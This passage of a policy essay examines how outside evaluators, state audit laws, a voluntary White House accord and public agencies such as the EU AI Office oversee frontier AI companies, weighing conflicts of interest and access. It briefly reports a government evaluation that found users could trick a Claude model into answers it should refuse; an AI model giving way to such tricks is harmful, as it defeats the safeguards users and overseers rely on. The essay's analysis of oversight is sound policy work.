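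Secrecy does less damage when the inspector has enforcement powers. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. If a bank examiner finds a problem in confidential papers, the regulator can order the bank to fix it without telling the public. METR can only persuade Anthropic privately or publish its findings, so every redaction weakens one of its two ways of influencing the company.

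### Who chooses the inspector, and who pays

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on the companies because it can't do these evaluations without access. When writing a critical report, METR would know that the company might not invite it back. Its blunt reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that it has resisted this pressure so far.

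Commercial auditors have a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, though Accenture's access is so far more limited than METR's. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation contract if its evaluators upset Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect an AI company while doing other significant business with it.

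Accounting provides a cautionary example of auditors' conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after large-scale accounting fraud, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent groups differ in how much evidence of danger they need before objecting to a release. A company that knows their past work can pick the group that needs the most evidence, without having to pressure it afterwards.

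A public body could remove much of this problem by charging every large developer a fee and assigning the evaluators itself. Twenty evaluators at $300,000 each per year would cost $6 million. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so that total is about 3% of what either plans to spend in an average year. Finding 20 qualified people with no ties to the companies would be harder than raising the money.

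### State audit laws and the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can show whether a company followed its procedures, kept proper records and trained its staff. It is poorly suited to catching a dangerous model before release, because models change a lot in a year. A law can solve this by combining the annual audit with a check before each major release.

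The Decoder groups SB 315 with the transparency bills that Anthropic has supported in California and New York. These bills mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further and proposes that qualified third parties test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers. Embedded evaluators currently have no power to stop a release.

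California's legislature has considered two other approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models would have had better protection against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers could still have released models that failed certification.

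This kind of incentive attracts companies that fear lawsuits, such as OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge. It also creates a market in which certifiers compete for customers, most easily by asking fewer questions. The bill addressed this by letting the attorney general withdraw a certifier's licence, which works only if the office has staff who can recognise a lax certification.

AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed to make auditors register with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and to let the public report auditors' misconduct. Registration would make it easier to find out that an auditor had a financial interest in the company it was auditing, but it wouldn't give auditors access to any company or decide what happens to a model that fails.

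The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker as law because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. CNBC quoted the accord as having companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company can meet that description with six researchers who have employee-level access or with two consultants who spend a week reading policies. The company also chooses the consequences of a bad finding, apart from damage to its reputation.

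The accord may still have some effect. It brought in companies that had made no pledge like Anthropic's, and thezvi's account suggests that OpenAI felt obliged to explain its November agreements by referring to the accord. A board committee that receives an auditor's written warning will also find it harder to claim ignorance later.

### What the public agencies can do

The European Commission has had the strongest powers since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Its fines, including those for refusing access,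 can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The British and American bodies have worked mainly through agreements with the companies. The official figures in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so they give only a rough idea of current capacity.

| Body | Staff or money | How it gets access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Legal powers | The Commission can require changes, restrict a model or impose a fine |
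| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year | Voluntary agreements | It can warn the company and publish |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Voluntary agreements | It can warn the company and publish |

The AI Office has the most power, but its 125 staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and their work on the AI Act covers much more than testing models. The British institute has more technical specialists but can't require companies to give them access.

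The companies can spend far more than the public agencies. OpenAI's review of its agents' past runs costs over $500,000 a day, so the American body's $10 million would have paid for about 20 days of it, and the British institute's annual budget would have covered less than six months. An agency can make the company do the search and then check a sample, so it doesn't need to match the company's spending. But it needs enough experts to notice when the company has searched in the wrong place.

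Government testers with modest resources have found real problems in AI models. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the institutes found that users could trick the model into giving answers it should have refused to give. Anthropic had agreed to the test and welcomed it, so the evaluation did not show what the institutes could have done if the company had said no.

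The agencies also draw on the same few experts as the companies. METR gives the European AI Office technical help and works with the British institute. This overlap could help, because if the Commission appointed a METR researcher, that researcher could demand documents that they can only request as Anthropic's guest. But if METR's other work depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation, the Commission would have to consider whether METR is independent enough.

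Other regulators don't need to know much about AI to force companies to hand over evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into the leading AI companies and can compel them to produce documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce records after Tumbler Ridge, but the company challenged the order in court. Getting evidence by legal order can therefore take longer than getting it at a company's invitation, even when the regulator eventually wins.

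### Voluntary access and the lesson of social media

Speed is a good argument for voluntary arrangements. METR's team was working inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge, while the Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. A voluntary agreement can also allow deeper scrutiny than a law whose drafters had to guess years earlier which records would matter. Companies and evaluators can learn from small pilots, such as the one that led METR and Redwood to expect greater transparency about redactions in future.

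The main argument against these arrangements is that the company can end them. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, draws on his experience at Twitter, where he co-founded a machine learning ethics team in 2017. Social networks were then opening some of their data to outside researchers. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track what spread on Facebook and Instagram.

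Losing access would be worse with chatbots. Researchers shut out of a social network can still look at public posts, but only the user and the company can see a private chat. Belli notes that without the company's help, an outsider would have to ask users to donate their conversations. People who use a chatbot to plan violence are unlikely to donate theirs.

Europe responded to the same problem by including researchers' access in the Digital Services Act. Belli says the AI Act and California's SB 53 still rely mainly on companies' own assessments and disclosures. That fairly describes the routine checks, in which the developer runs its own tests and writes the report. The Commission's new powers let it investigate beyond those reports in Europe, but its officials have to suspect a problem and have the staff to pursue it.

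Governments could combine the two approaches. A law could let companies and evaluators work out the details of access, but require every large developer to have an evaluator and to give a regulator 90 days' notice and a reason before dismissing it. The law could also give the evaluator the right to show the regulator its unredacted report. Anthropic could then keep its roadmap from competitors, and an official with the power to act would still see the evidence.
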